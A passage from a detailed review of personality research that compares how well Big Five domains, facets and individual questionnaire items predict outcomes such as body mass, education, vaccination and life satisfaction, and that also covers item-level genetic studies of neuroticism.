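| Mõttus and colleagues (ten outcomes) | 240 | 10 | 3.7% | 6.4% | 10.5% |

Relative gains can make these differences look larger than they are. In the American data, items explained 26% more than domains when comparing their averages across outcomes, but 42% more when averaging the relative gains for each outcome. An outcome that domains hardly predict can show a very large relative gain from a tiny absolute one. In Estonia, the median ratio of item accuracy to domain accuracy was 2.1, but the average was above 10, mostly because domains explained 0.2% of the variation in body mass index (BMI, weight divided by squared height) and items explained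 14.1%.

Item-based predictions were also more specific to their outcome. Stewart and colleagues tested how well a model built for one outcome predicted the others. They used a scale where 1 means it did about as well as the models built for those outcomes. In the first survey, the average was .45 for domains, .40 for facets and .31 for items, and the second survey had the same ordering. Domain models partly predict that people with desirable traits have desirable lives, whatever the outcome, and item models do this less.

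Adding up items discards much of their information, but most of what is lost has little predictive value. *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies* uses an entropy-based measure of the distinct information in a set of scores. It reports that domain scores keep an average of only 6.7% of the information in the items across several questionnaires. Yet the American domain scores predicted about four fifths as well as the items did. Much of the lost information must therefore be random error or differences that do not matter for these outcomes.

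### Outcomes where items help and where they do not

Results for individual outcomes vary widely around these averages, as these selected Estonian results show. The last column gives the accuracy of predictions from the item residuals, without the 30 facets.

| Outcome (Estonia) | Domains | Facets | Items | Item residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.7% | 16.7% | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| BMI | 0.2% | 7.9% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
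| Units of alcohol in a year | 5.6% | 2.6% | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Smoking history | 1.6% | 3.7% | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| Eating vegetables or fruit | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Walking | 0.2% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Eating sweets | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Items improve predictions of education most clearly, including in Britain, where accuracy rose from 13.6% with domains to 21.2% with items. It also rose from 7.6% to 11.5% for income and from 1.6% to 3.2% for voting in the last election. But items did not improve predictions of high blood pressure (0.9% with either), the number of cigarettes smokers had per day (1.3%) or the age of a person's partner (0.2%). Domains predicted sleeping enough better than any other British outcome, and items raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 15.8%.

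Eating sweets was the only Estonian outcome that items predicted worse than facets did. The difference of 0.9 points is smaller than the variation between random splits, so it is better interpreted as no gain from using items than as a loss.

The items behind a prediction can explain why a summed score performs poorly. Among Estonians, disliking crowded parties was one of the strongest correlates of drinking frequently, while liking them was one of the strongest correlates of drinking large amounts. Mõttus and colleagues suggest that people who often drink small amounts tend to be inhibited, while those who drink larger amounts may do so for social reasons. The items most strongly linked to education concern liking mental challenges, enjoying puzzles and being curious about many things. These tastes may lead people to stay in education, or education may cultivate them, and an accurate prediction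 does not show which explanation is right.

The breadth of an outcome had no noticeable relation to how much items added to its prediction in two studies. Seeboth and Mõttus had 19 people rate how broad each outcome was, and Stewart and colleagues used 11 raters. One might have expected broad traits to predict broad outcomes best, since an outcome such as income is the cumulative result of many kinds of behaviour. Life satisfaction may be an exception to this finding, since an earlier study found no significant links between it and item residuals.

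### Many small weights

These predictions combine many items, each of which contributes little. In Britain, the elastic net gave non-zero weights to about two thirds of the 50 items for a typical outcome. When fitted to the whole Estonian sample, it kept between 37 items (for eating vegetables) and 143 (for education). The items' random errors partly cancel when the model adds the items up, as they do in an ordinary scale.

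Single items predicted BMI only weakly in the study of nuances in seven countries. Mõttus and colleagues correlated each of the 240 NEO items with BMI in five of the countries. The median correlation, ignoring signs, was .02, so a typical item accounted for 0.04% of the variance in BMI. The strongest residual in the pooled results, for an item about overeating favourite foods, correlated with BMI at .16, accounting for 2.6% of the variance. Single items can correlate more strongly with an outcome that is also a questionnaire answer. Stewart and colleagues found correlations of .20 to .27 between self-reported criminal behaviour and each of five items, including those about behaving irresponsibly, starting arguments and leaving a mess.

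To see what the small correlations achieved together, Mõttus and colleagues computed them in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States and used them as weights for people in Denmark:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{240} r_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here $r_j$ is the correlation of item $j$ with BMI in the other four countries and $z_{ij}$ is the Danish person's standardised answer. This score correlated .25 with actual BMI, or about 6% of the variance. Swapping the roles of Denmark and Canada gave a correlation of .21. The country and the language were both new, so the prediction cannot depend on the peculiarities of one sample.

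If 240 items were uncorrelated with each other and each correlated at .02 with BMI, together they would explain 240 × .02², or 9.6%, of its variance. Real items overlap, and researchers must estimate the weights from limited data, so the actual figure is lower. Establishing any one of these correlations would take a much larger sample. A study needs about 20,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .02 at the usual 5% level, and about 52,000 at the stricter threshold used to correct for 240 tests.

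Seeboth and Mõttus compare predicting outcomes from personality to predicting them from genes. People differ at millions of single positions in their DNA. Geneticists used to test a few promising genes at a time, and few of the findings held up. They now test every measured position for a link with an outcome such as educational attainment, and nearly all the links are tiny. A *polygenic score* adds up the variants a person carries, each weighted by its effect in other people. Such scores can explain around 10% of the differences in intelligence or education. Geneticists often improve them by including variants that are not statistically significant, since many small effects are real even when no single study can confirm them. By analogy, Seeboth and Mõttus call an outcome *polynuanced* if it depends on a large number of narrow characteristics.

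A DNA variant may predict a disease only because people usually inherit it with a nearby variant that affects the disease. Similarly, a questionnaire item may predict an outcome because it correlates with a nuance that the questionnaire doesn't measure. The analogy is limited because the genome is a fixed set of physical positions, while nobody knows how many nuances exist, and another questionnaire would sample different ones. A person's DNA also comes before their body weight, but years of being overweight can change how they answer questions about food and self-discipline.

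Current questionnaires probably sample nuances badly. The designers of the Big Five Inventory–2 removed candidate items that seemed to measure anything besides the five domains and their facets, so Stewart and colleagues regard the gain they found as an underestimate. One remedy is to start from a much larger pool of items. *A bottom-up approach dramatically increases the predictability of body mass* builds new factors from such a pool and compares their prediction of BMI with that of a standard questionnaire's domains, facets and items.

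### More predictors and overfitting

Testing on new people removes the automatic advantage of having more weights. It even reverses it, because every weight contains some estimation error, and in new people those errors only add noise. Suppose $p$ uncorrelated predictors could explain a share $R^2$ of an outcome if one knew the ideal weights. If a researcher estimates the weights by ordinary regression from $n$ people, the accuracy to expect in new people is roughly

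$$R^2\times\frac{R^2}{R^2+\dfrac{p\,(1-R^2)}{n-p-1}}$$

Imagine an outcome for which 240 items could ideally explain 10% and five domains 5%. The formula gives these expected accuracies:

| People in the fitting group | Five domains | 240 items |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| 2,670 (as in Estonia) | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 8.2% |

With 500 people, the domains predict far better than the items, although the items contain twice as much information. The two predict equally well at about 2,200 people. Penalised regression lowers that number by reducing the noise in the weights, but small samples still hide any advantage the items have. In the Estonian results, the 30 facets predicted alcohol units worse than the five domains built from them, which may be the same effect.

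Seeboth and Mõttus checked their procedure with simulated data in which five latent traits alone produced both the 50 items and the outcomes. Domains then predicted better than items in 83% of cases, and items were on average 96% as accurate as domains. In the real data, items predicted better than domains, so domains alone cannot explain the results. The simulation included no facets, so it does not rule out that facets explain the items' advantage.

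Out-of-sample testing has other limits. The test group comes from the same country as the training group, answers the same questionnaire and shares any habit of answering that links items to outcomes. For 33 of the 40 British outcomes, the 99% confidence intervals for items and domains did not overlap, but those intervals describe the average over 100 splits of the same people. Splitting the sample 10,000 times would make them much narrower without adding any participants. The consistency across three samples is better evidence than the intervals.

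Newer studies extend the comparison to other languages, but not to larger samples. Nielsen and Kajonius (2024) compared the three levels in 440 Swedes, using a 120-item questionnaire and the elastic net. By the formula above, even if all 440 went into the fitting group, 120 items that could ideally explain 10% would reach only 2.3% under ordinary regression, against 4.1% for domains that could ideally explain 5%. Penalisation would help, but a sample that small can hardly settle the question either way. Stewart, Diaz and colleagues (2024), in *The ways of the world?*, note that earlier evidence comes mostly from Western samples. They examine how well links between traits and outcomes replicate across three language groups, including 1,232 English speakers and 1,604 Russian speakers.

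### Items that restate the outcome

An item about overeating predicts body weight simply because its content overlaps with the outcome. Such overlap favours items over broader scores, because a regression on items can put a large weight on that one question, while in a facet score it counts for only a quarter or an eighth of the total.

The overlap is most serious in the American study. One of its outcomes, negative temperament, includes a statement about mood changing without good reason, and the personality questionnaire has an item about being temperamental and getting emotional easily. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that outcomes such as forgiveness and gratitude may themselves be aspects of personality. They did not rerun the analysis without the overlapping items, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain from 18.0% to 20.9% depends on them.

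Seeboth and Mõttus compared the content of their items with the outcomes for which items added most, such as voting, smoking, income, BMI and the number of cars a person owns. None of the 50 items is about any of these. Some other outcomes are closer in content to the items. For example, the questionnaire includes "I often feel blue", and one outcome is depression. But items improved the prediction of depression by only 19%, compared with an average of 30%, and the gains for optimism and feeling in control were also below average. If overlap in content explained the gains, these psychological outcomes should have gained the most.

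The NEO-PI-3 used in Estonia has the two overeating items but none about smoking or alcohol. When Mõttus and colleagues left out the overeating items' contributions to the BMI predictions in the test groups, accuracy fell from 14.1% to 8.1%, so two of the 240 items accounted for about two fifths of the accuracy. The other 238 still predicted BMI about as well as the facet model (7.9%), which included the overeating items.

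To test how much domains depend on a few items, Seeboth and Mõttus also removed the five most predictive items for each outcome from the domain scores. This reduced the domains' average accuracy by 19%, while removing five random items reduced it by about 1%. We would expect some extra loss even if only the domain mattered, because the items that best measure a domain may also predict best. But domain scores would be unlikely to depend so much on five of 50 items if the items within each domain were interchangeable.

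### Recombining the residuals

In *The finer details?*, Stewart and colleagues removed all 15 facets from every item, which also removed the five domains. The residuals still explained 20.0% of the variance, compared with 20.9% for the original items. In Britain, removing the domains lowered accuracy only from 5.45% to 5.11%. They raise the possibility that nuances supply all of the predictive power and that broad traits predict only because they contain nuances.

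The way they made the residuals undermines this argument. As in the HEXACO example, they left each item out of its own facet score, so a single residual contains little of the facet, but the prediction model uses all the residuals at once.

Take a facet with four items, $x_1$ to $x_4$, whose sum is $S$. Regressing each item on the sum of the other three, with a slope of $b$, leaves the residual

$$e_i=x_i-b\,(S-x_i)$$

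Adding up the four residuals gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} e_i=S-b\,(4S-S)=(1-3b)\,S$$

The residuals add up to the facet score $S$ on a smaller scale. If the items correlate at .36, $b$ is about .21 and the sum is .37 × $S$. Someone who scores one point above average on all four items has four residuals of about +.37, which add up to 1.49. Someone who scores two points above average on two items and average on the others has residuals of about +1.58, +1.58, −.84 and −.84, which also add up to 1.49. Both people have a facet score of 4. A regression that weights the four residuals equally therefore still uses the broad trait that the researchers thought they had removed.

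The same principle holds with 15 facets. The 60 residuals are 60 different mixtures of the same 60 answers, and except in special cases one can solve for the original answers. Ordinary regression would then make identical predictions from the residuals and the raw items, whether the outcome depended on nuances, facets or domains. The finding that removing the broad traits barely reduced predictive accuracy is therefore what we should expect in all three cases. The same thing happened with facets, which explained 18.0% of the variance both before and after Stewart and colleagues removed the domains from them.

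Any loss of accuracy comes from penalised regression, which discourages large weights. The recombined facet requires larger weights because it is on a smaller scale. The weights must be more than twice as large for a four-item facet and more than four times as large for an eight-item NEO facet, assuming the same correlation between items. The penalty also tends to be heavier when there are many items, few people and a weakly predictable outcome.

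All of this applies to the Estonian study, where using residuals lowered average accuracy from 10.5% to 5.5%. Accuracy fell by only a tenth for education but by four fifths for eating vegetables. Mõttus and colleagues conclude that unique item content drives some outcomes and broader traits drive others. They may be right, but the penalty could produce a similar pattern, since education was the most predictable outcome and needed the least shrinkage.

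Researchers could prevent the recombination by keeping each item in its own facet score. The residuals within a facet would then always add up to zero, and no weighting could restore the facet. But each residual would also lose some of its own content. A simpler solution is to include the facet scores as predictors alongside the residuals and measure what the residuals explain beyond the facets.

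Mõttus and colleagues did this in Denmark, using a score built from item residuals weighted by the correlations in the other four countries. The score had a standardised regression weight of .15 for BMI in a model that also included the 30 facets, age and gender. The weight fell to .11 when they left out all the items of the Impulsiveness facet, including the two about overeating. Squaring these weights gives an upper limit on the share of variance that the residuals add, about 2.3% with the Impulsiveness items and 1.2% without them. Nuances therefore slightly improved the prediction of body mass beyond all 30 facets together, but the test covered only this outcome.

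## Outcome studies that use other people's ratings

Researchers can measure body mass directly, but for many other outcomes they rely on participants' own reports. The same person then describes both the trait and the outcome, so any lasting habit in how they answer questions affects both. Someone who tends to describe themselves flatteringly will claim to be both calm and happy, whether or not calm people really are happier.

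If calmness and happiness are unrelated, but this habit accounts for 20% of the variance in people's self-ratings of each, the two self-ratings will correlate at √.20 × √.20 = .20. If a friend rates the person's calmness instead, the correlation drops to zero, because the person's habit does not influence the friend's answers.

Item-based predictions may be more vulnerable to this problem than domain-based ones. Balanced wording protects domain scores from some answering habits, but a model that uses many items can capture a habit by combining its small effects on each item. If 100 otherwise unrelated items each share 5% of their variance with the habit, their sum measures it with a reliability of (100 × .05)/(1 + 99 × .05), or .84.

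For some outcomes the bias seems to be small. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* (Jokela, 2024) used two surveys in which about 12,600 people rated the health problems of imaginary patients. Everyone read the same descriptions, so differences between the ratings showed how readily each person calls a problem severe. The Big Five correlated below .10 with these ratings, and adjusting for the ratings barely changed the links between personality and self-reported health problems. Jokela tested only broad domains, so items could be more vulnerable to this bias.

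### Vaccination records in Estonia

One solution is to take the outcome from a source independent of the participant. In *Self- and informant-reported personality traits and vaccination against COVID-19*, Arumäe, Realo and colleagues (2024) used medical records to find out which members of the Estonian Biobank had received at least one vaccine dose by 2 May 2022. The 56,575 participants had rated themselves on the 100 Nuances of Personality, a pool of 198 items that covers a wider range of traits than a standard Big Five questionnaire. For 15,244 of them, someone who knew them well had also rated them on the same items.

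About 87% of the participants were vaccinated, so a model could have been right 87% of the time by calling everyone vaccinated. To prevent this, the researchers kept all 7,283 unvaccinated people and drew an equal number of vaccinated people at random. They fitted elastic net models on three quarters of this group and tested them on the rest. With equal groups, guessing is right half the time, and the correlation between predicted and actual status is about twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%.

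| Predictors of vaccination | Correct | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five domains, adjusted for age, sex and education | 54% | .08 |
| 198 items, adjusted for age, sex and education | 66% | .31 |
| Age, sex, education, occupation and residence | 62% | .25 |
| 198 items, unadjusted | 71% | .42 |
| 198 items and the five demographic variables | 72% | .43 |

The 54% comes from informant-rated domains, which predicted slightly better than self-rated ones. In most other comparisons self-ratings predicted better, although the informant models were trained on data from far fewer people.

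Arumäe and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 198 items was associated with vaccination, first in self-ratings and then in informant ratings. The two sets of estimates correlated at .87. In both kinds of rating, vaccinated people were described as more interested in science, more worried and less spiritual. The domains were less consistent across raters. Low Openness was associated with vaccination in both kinds of rating, but high Neuroticism was only in self-ratings and high Agreeableness only in informant ratings.

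Vaccinated people were more politically liberal, which usually goes with high Openness, but they were also more conventional, less eccentric and less fond of variety, all of which go with low Openness. These links partly cancel out when the items are summed, so the domain score can hide them.

The gap between .08 and .31 still overstates what narrow traits add to broad ones. The researchers assigned only 106 of the 198 items to a domain, so the item model could use 92 items that the domain scores left out. The strongest predictors included belief in scientific explanations and spirituality, which the researchers say do not fit any Big Five domain. A sixth or seventh broad trait might have captured some of what these items predicted. The researchers also did not score facets from the pool, so the comparison cannot separate what nuances add from what facets add.

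The links also depended on who was studied. When the researchers fitted a model to self-ratings in one education group and applied it to the other, its error rate rose from 31% to 44% with items, and from 41% to 57% with domains, which is worse than guessing.

Medical records keep the participant's answering habits out of the outcome, but they cannot show whether the personality difference or the vaccination decision came first. Vaccines became available to all Estonian adults in May 2021, and participants answered the questionnaire between November 2021 and April 2022. By then most of them had decided whether to get vaccinated, and the government had at times barred unvaccinated people from public events. Being barred could have led some of them to agree more strongly with "Rebel against authority". Informants probably often knew whether the person was vaccinated, which could have influenced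 their ratings too.

A second sample of 3,168 people had completed the NEO-PI-3 about ten years before the pandemic. Neither its domains nor its facets predicted vaccination. But the sample included only 450 unvaccinated people, which left about 225 people in the balanced test group. A correlation must reach about .13 to be significant in a group that small, so the test could not have detected one as weak as the domains' .08. The null result therefore does not show that earlier personality is irrelevant to vaccination.

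### Life satisfaction rated by two people

Researchers have to ask people about life satisfaction because no official record shows it. In *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) analysed 20,886 Estonian speakers from the same biobank survey, each of whom had a self-rating and an informant rating. They added 768 Russian speakers from Estonia and 600 English speakers from various countries, who took part in pairs and rated each other.

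Three items in the pool measured satisfaction: "Am happy with my life", "Feel that my life lacks direction" and "Have a dark outlook on the future". The researchers removed an item about feeling hopeless because it was as closely related to these three as they were to each other. They also removed near-duplicates and a few items about health and looks, leaving 136 personality items.

They then corrected for error with the help of the second rater. Let $\rho$ be the true correlation between a trait $x$ and satisfaction $y$, with the subscripts $s$ for self-ratings and $i$ for informant ratings. Let $a$ be the correlation of a trait rating with the person's true trait level, and $b$ the same for satisfaction. If the two raters' errors are unrelated, then

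$$r_{x_s y_i}=a_s b_i\rho \qquad r_{x_i y_s}=a_i b_s\rho \qquad r_{x_s x_i}=a_s a_i \qquad r_{y_s y_i}=b_s b_i$$

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the product of the last two cancels every $a$ and $b$, which leaves

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{r_{x_s y_i}\; r_{x_i y_s}}{r_{x_s x_i}\; r_{y_s y_i}}}$$

Because these terms cancel, the formula works even if people know themselves better than their informants do.

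For emotional stability, the reverse of Neuroticism, self-ratings correlated at .28 with informant-rated satisfaction, and informant ratings correlated at .21 with self-rated satisfaction. Self-ratings and informant ratings correlated at .56 for emotional stability and .48 for satisfaction. The corrected correlation is therefore √(.28 × .21)/√(.56 × .48) = .47.

| Link with life satisfaction (Estonian speakers) | Self-ratings only | Informant ratings only | Corrected |
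|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .34 | .41 | .47 |
| Extraversion | .36 | .34 | .43 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 | .27 | .30 |
| Agreeableness | .11 | .09 | .04 |
| Openness | .10 | .07 | .02 |

The links with Agreeableness and Openness almost disappear, as we would expect if shared answering habits had produced much of them. The links with the other three traits become stronger, because random error and raters' private interpretations had weakened them more than shared habits had strengthened them.

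Mõttus and colleagues used the same logic for predictions from many traits at once. They fitted elastic net models to data from two thirds of the Estonian speakers, tested them on the remaining third, and then applied the Estonian models to the two other samples.

| Corrected accuracy | Estonian | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains | .79 | .74 | .64 |
| 136 items (134 in English) | .88 | .90 | .84 |
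| Three items | .81 | .82 | .82 |

The three items were about feeling misunderstood, finding nothing exciting and postponing decisions. Among Estonian speakers, the three together predicted satisfaction about as well as the five domains did, and in the other two samples they predicted it better.

In the Estonian sample, domains explained 62% of the variance and items explained 77%. With self-ratings alone and no correction, the accuracies were .64 for domains and .75 for items, or 41% and 56% of the variance. Items had an advantage of 15 percentage points in both cases, so it probably does not come from shared answering habits.

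The corrected figures are estimates for ideal measurements, which are not available in practice. The uncorrected predictions from one rater's answers to the items correlated at .45 to .47 with the other rater's judgement of satisfaction, explaining about 21% of the variance. The correction also fails if both raters share a mistaken impression, which is possible because more than half of the informants were spouses or partners. If a shared, overly positive view had added .05 to each of the four correlations for emotional stability, the true correlation with satisfaction would be .41 instead of .47. The accuracy of the item model would hardly change under the same assumption, because the numerator and denominator used to calculate it are closer in value.

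Alternatively, informants may not see satisfaction at all and may infer it from visible traits such as cheerfulness. To test this, the researchers dropped the informants' satisfaction ratings and linked self-rated satisfaction only to informant-rated personality. Accuracy was still as high as .83 among Estonian speakers.

A passing mood could also affect ratings of personality and satisfaction, but it would not last for years. The researchers had ratings from about ten years earlier for 514 participants. Models trained on other people's recent answers estimated these participants' earlier satisfaction from their recent personality ratings, with a corrected accuracy of .75 for items and .61 for domains.

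### Schimmack's two-facet explanation

Mõttus and colleagues analysed items and domains but not facets, arguing that psychologists do not agree on a set of facets. Ulrich Schimmack, a well-being researcher at the University of Toronto Mississauga, objected to this in a 2024 blog article, *Nuisances in personality and wellbeing research*. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that two facets, depression and cheerfulness, predicted life satisfaction better than the domains they belong to, and that other facets added little. He argued that researchers who make a case for nuances have to show that nuances add to what these two facets already predict.

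Schimmack reanalysed the English-speaking sample, whose data were public. He used both raters' answers to build latent variables for depression, cheerfulness and satisfaction, so that only what the raters agreed on counted as valid. The two facets, depression (weight −.69) and cheerfulness (.35), together explained about 80% of the variance in satisfaction, at least as much as the full item model had explained in that sample.

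Schimmack then added two of the strongest items. The two facets explained nearly all of the valid variance in "Find that nothing excites me", leaving an estimated 8% that was not significantly different from zero. They left more of "Often feel that others misunderstand me" unexplained, at 46%, but adding the part specific to that item raised the explained variance only from 81.2% to 83.3% (p = .03). He therefore attributes about 2 percentage points of the explained variance to nuances.

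That test is narrow because it covers two items chosen from more than 130, in a sample of 600 people. If an outcome depends on many small contributions, as Seeboth and Mõttus propose, any one item would add little to its prediction.

Schimmack (2024), in *Personality and Life-Satisfaction*, later found larger contributions himself. This manuscript added the Estonian speakers and three groups from a Canadian study in which students and their parents rated one another. He first used all of the Big Five except Openness to explain satisfaction, and then added the parts of narrower traits that the domains did not share.

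| Variance in life satisfaction | Big Five | Added by narrower traits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 47% | 51% | 98% |
| Estonian speakers | 43% | 21% | 64% |
| Canadian students | 33% | 33% | 66% |
| Their mothers | 25% | 19% | 44% |
| Their fathers | 32% | 6% | 38% |

In the first two samples, the narrower traits included individual items as well as the two facets. These items added 21 points among English speakers and 10 among Estonian speakers, much more than the earlier 2 points. Schimmack distrusts these gains because they came from different items in the two samples, and they may be artefacts of the method.

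The totals are also less exact than they look. A total of 98% would mean that almost nothing except personality affects how satisfied people are. Adding up shares of variance requires the Big Five to be independent, and if they were, their squared weights would add up to their combined share. For the Estonian speakers, the squared weights in the manuscript add up to 32% instead of 43%. For the English speakers, they add up to 54%, which would push the total above 100%.

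### Measuring satisfaction and dividing shared variance

Despite their dispute, Schimmack and his opponents both count what two raters agree on as valid and treat the rest as error. Both also conclude that the Big Five alone miss a good part of the link, and find that low mood and a lack of enjoyment matter most. Mõttus and colleagues had themselves found, in the ratings from ten years earlier, that depression and positive emotions were among four NEO facets that accounted for much of the link.

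They disagree about the data on how much personality explains in total. Schimmack estimates that it explains about half of the variance, well below the 77% that the item model implies. He suspects that participants treated the satisfaction items as more personality questions because both appeared in the same block. In the Canadian study, participants answered three items from the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a standard questionnaire, before any questions about personality. There, personality explained 49% of the variance on average, close to his overall estimate.

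The Canadian figures also show that item order is not the whole explanation. Students and parents answered the items in the same order, but personality explained 66% of the variance in satisfaction for students and only 38% for fathers. Schimmack suggests that circumstances explain less for students because their lives are more similar. Students' satisfaction did vary less than their parents'.

The Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, which had published the multi-rater study, rejected his manuscript, *Personality and Life-Satisfaction* (2024). One reviewer, who had supplied the data, pointed out that the manuscript wrongly describes the original measure of satisfaction as a single item. The reviewer also asked how totals of 64% in the large Estonian sample and 66% among students could lead to a conclusion of about 50%.

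His main answer on item order is that the results held when the researchers replaced overall satisfaction with satisfaction in eight areas of life. He says these eight were not among the personality items, but that is true only of job, career choice, finances, home and country. The published paper took the other three, about relationships, health and appearance, from the personality pool. The five separate items still weaken Schimmack's objection, because the traits associated with them were broadly similar to those associated with overall satisfaction.

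Additional data support the three-item measure, though less clearly in English. With random error removed, it correlated with the Satisfaction with Life Scale at .95 among Estonian speakers, .90 among Russian speakers and .80 among English speakers. Schimmack's 80% figure comes from the English sample, which had the lowest correlation. Schimmack has called for an experiment that randomly assigns people to answer the satisfaction items either first or among the personality items, which could settle the question of order.

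He also finds the agreement between raters suspiciously high. In his model of the English data, the two raters' satisfaction scores correlated at .74, compared with .30 to .40 in earlier work, and he wonders whether one person sometimes filled in both forms. If so, using a second rater would no longer remove shared bias. But agreement was also high among Estonian speakers, whose observed correlation of .48 rises to roughly .64 after correcting for the unreliability of a three-item score. A problem specific to the English pairs is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

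The dispute over nuances is mostly about modelling. Schimmack enters the broader traits first and credits an item only with what it predicts beyond them. Mõttus and colleagues enter all the items together and test how well the best combination predicts satisfaction in new people. "Find that nothing excites me" is a useful predictor under either approach, but Schimmack counts it as a marker of low cheerfulness, while Mõttus and colleagues count it as a nuance. A second reviewer for the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology also says the answer depends on how a model divides the variance that facets share with domains.

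Using depression as a facet raises a further problem. Depression scales include items about feeling discouraged or giving up when things go wrong, which is close in meaning to having a dark outlook on the future. Mõttus and colleagues had removed the item about hopelessness to avoid this kind of overlap. Part of the 80% that Schimmack attributes to two facets may therefore arise because the depression items partly measure satisfaction itself.

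Unlike the Danish analysis of body mass, neither side reports what items add to a full set of facets. The large Estonian sample would be the best one for testing this.

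## Genetic, age and coaching studies of narrow traits

Prediction alone can't show whether a narrow trait has causes of its own, however one divides the variance in life satisfaction. Better evidence would come from an influence that affects one narrow trait but not others in the same domain. Researchers have looked for such influences in people's DNA, in the effects of age, and in a coaching programme designed to change personality.

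### Genetic variants behind single items

Twin studies estimate how much genetic differences matter in total, without identifying any of them. To identify them, researchers use a *genome-wide association study*, or GWAS, the method behind polygenic scores. At each position they test, a person carries zero, one or two copies of the rarer DNA letter. For one position after another, researchers fit a regression such as

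$$y_i = a + b\,g_i + \text{controls}$$

where $y_i$ is person $i$'s score and $g_i$ is the number of copies. Because they run so many tests, they accept a result only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. That is .05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent positions, since people usually inherit neighbouring variants together.

*Item-level analyses reveal genetic heterogeneity in neuroticism* (Nagel, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) used data from 380,506 participants in the UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older Britons. The participants had answered 12 yes-or-no questions about neuroticism, such as whether they were worriers or often felt lonely. The researchers ran one GWAS on the sum of the 12 answers and a separate one on each question.

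They found 255 regions of the genome with at least one significant variant. Of these, 75 were significant for both the sum and at least one item, 42 only for the sum, and 138 only for one or more items. Analysing only the sum would have missed those 138 regions, more than half of the total.

This can happen because a variant that affects only one item is much harder to detect in the sum of all 12. Suppose the items are standardised and correlate with each other at .30 on average, which fits the correlations in this sample. The variance of their sum is then 12 + 12 × 11 × .30 = 51.6, and its standard deviation is 7.2. A variant that shifts only one item by a small amount $b$ shifts the standardised sum by $b$/7.2, so detecting it in the sum would take about 50 times as many people as detecting it in the item. A variant that shifts all 12 items by $b$ shifts the standardised sum by 12$b$/7.2,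 or 1.7$b$, and is easier to detect there than in a single item. The sum is the better place to look when a variant shifts at least eight items by $b$.

However, a region that was significant only for items doesn't necessarily affect only those items. A variant can have a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for one item and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the sum, so that it passes the threshold for the item but not the sum, even though the difference isn't meaningful. Testing 12 items also gives a variant 12 chances to pass. Few of the results should be false positives, since 13 analyses at this threshold should produce fewer than one false region in total. But the figure of 138 probably includes both variants with narrow effects and variants with broad effects that just missed the threshold for the sum.

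Genetic correlations avoid this problem because they use all the variants, significant or not. A *genetic correlation* measures how closely the variants' effects on one item match their effects on another. It is 1 if the same variants affect both items in the same proportions. Random mistakes in answering don't lower it, because they weaken all of an item's apparent genetic effects to the same degree.

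Genetic correlations between the 12 items averaged about .63. The lowest, .38, was between being irritable and worrying too long after an embarrassing experience. The highest, .91, was between mood swings and feeling fed-up, and even its 95% confidence interval excluded 1. Nagel and colleagues divided the participants into two samples of roughly 110,000 and 270,000 people. Each item had a genetic correlation close to 1 with itself across the samples, and the pattern of high and low correlations between items was almost identical in both.

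Most of this genetic difference is broader than a nuance. Eight of the items formed two clusters, which Nagel and colleagues call *depressed affect* (lonely, miserable, moody, fed-up) and *worry* (nervous, worried, tense, suffering from nerves). In the smaller sample, genetic correlations averaged .84 within a cluster and .59 between items from different clusters. If each item's genetic variance consists of a general part, a part shared within its cluster and a part of its own, these averages give a rough split:

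| Part of an item's genetic variance | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both clusters | .59 | 59% |
| Shared only within the cluster | .84 − .59 | 25% |
| Specific to the item | 1 − .84 | 16% |

The clusters resemble ordinary facets of neuroticism, so facets account for more of the genetic difference than nuances do. Common variants explain about 10% of the differences between people on one of these items, so the variants' item-specific effects explain about 1.6%, which is small but probably not zero. Nagel and colleagues recommend using item-level analysis to find clusters of genetically similar items, then studying those clusters.

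Adding up items can also hide genetic links with other characteristics. Items from the two clusters had significant genetic correlations with body mass index, but in opposite directions, so the correlations largely cancelled out in the sum. Genetic variants associated with smoking overlapped with those for the depressed-affect items but not with those for the worry items.

Nothing in people's lives can change which genetic variants they carry, so genetic studies avoid one of the ambiguities in the prediction studies. But a variant may still affect a questionnaire answer indirectly. For example, a variant that affects body weight could make people feel miserable because of how others treat them.

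A variant can also correlate with personality without affecting it if it is more common in regions where living conditions differ. Comparing siblings protects best against this, because each child inherits a random selection of a parent's variants. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) review such comparisons for the Big Five domains in *Personality Genomics* and conclude that this kind of confounding is small. Nagel and colleagues adjusted for ancestry and neighbourhood deprivation but excluded relatives from their sample, so they could not make the same check for single items.

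The largest recent genome-wide association study of personality examined the Big Five domains. In the preprint *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (2025), Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues combined 46 cohorts, with 611,000 to 1.14 million people for each domain. They found 1,257 lead variants, and common variants together explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the variance, depending on the domain. *Nature* published the study in September 2026 as *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*.

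The *Personality Genomics* review lists facets and nuances among the next steps. The Estonian Biobank is one suitable resource. *Cohort Profiles*, which describes the biobank's personality data, reports that 77,400 people have rated themselves on the 100 Nuances of Personality items. That is about a fifth of Nagel and colleagues' sample, so a genetic variant would need an effect about 2.2 times as large to pass the same significance threshold.

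### Age and sex differences in item residuals

Age offers a similar advantage because a person's answers cannot change it. Henry and colleagues correlated the residuals of the HEXACO items with age and compared them between men and women. After correction for multiple testing, about half of the 100 residuals were associated with age and 71 differed by sex. Mõttus and colleagues had found that 43% of the NEO residuals were associated with age and 44% differed by sex.

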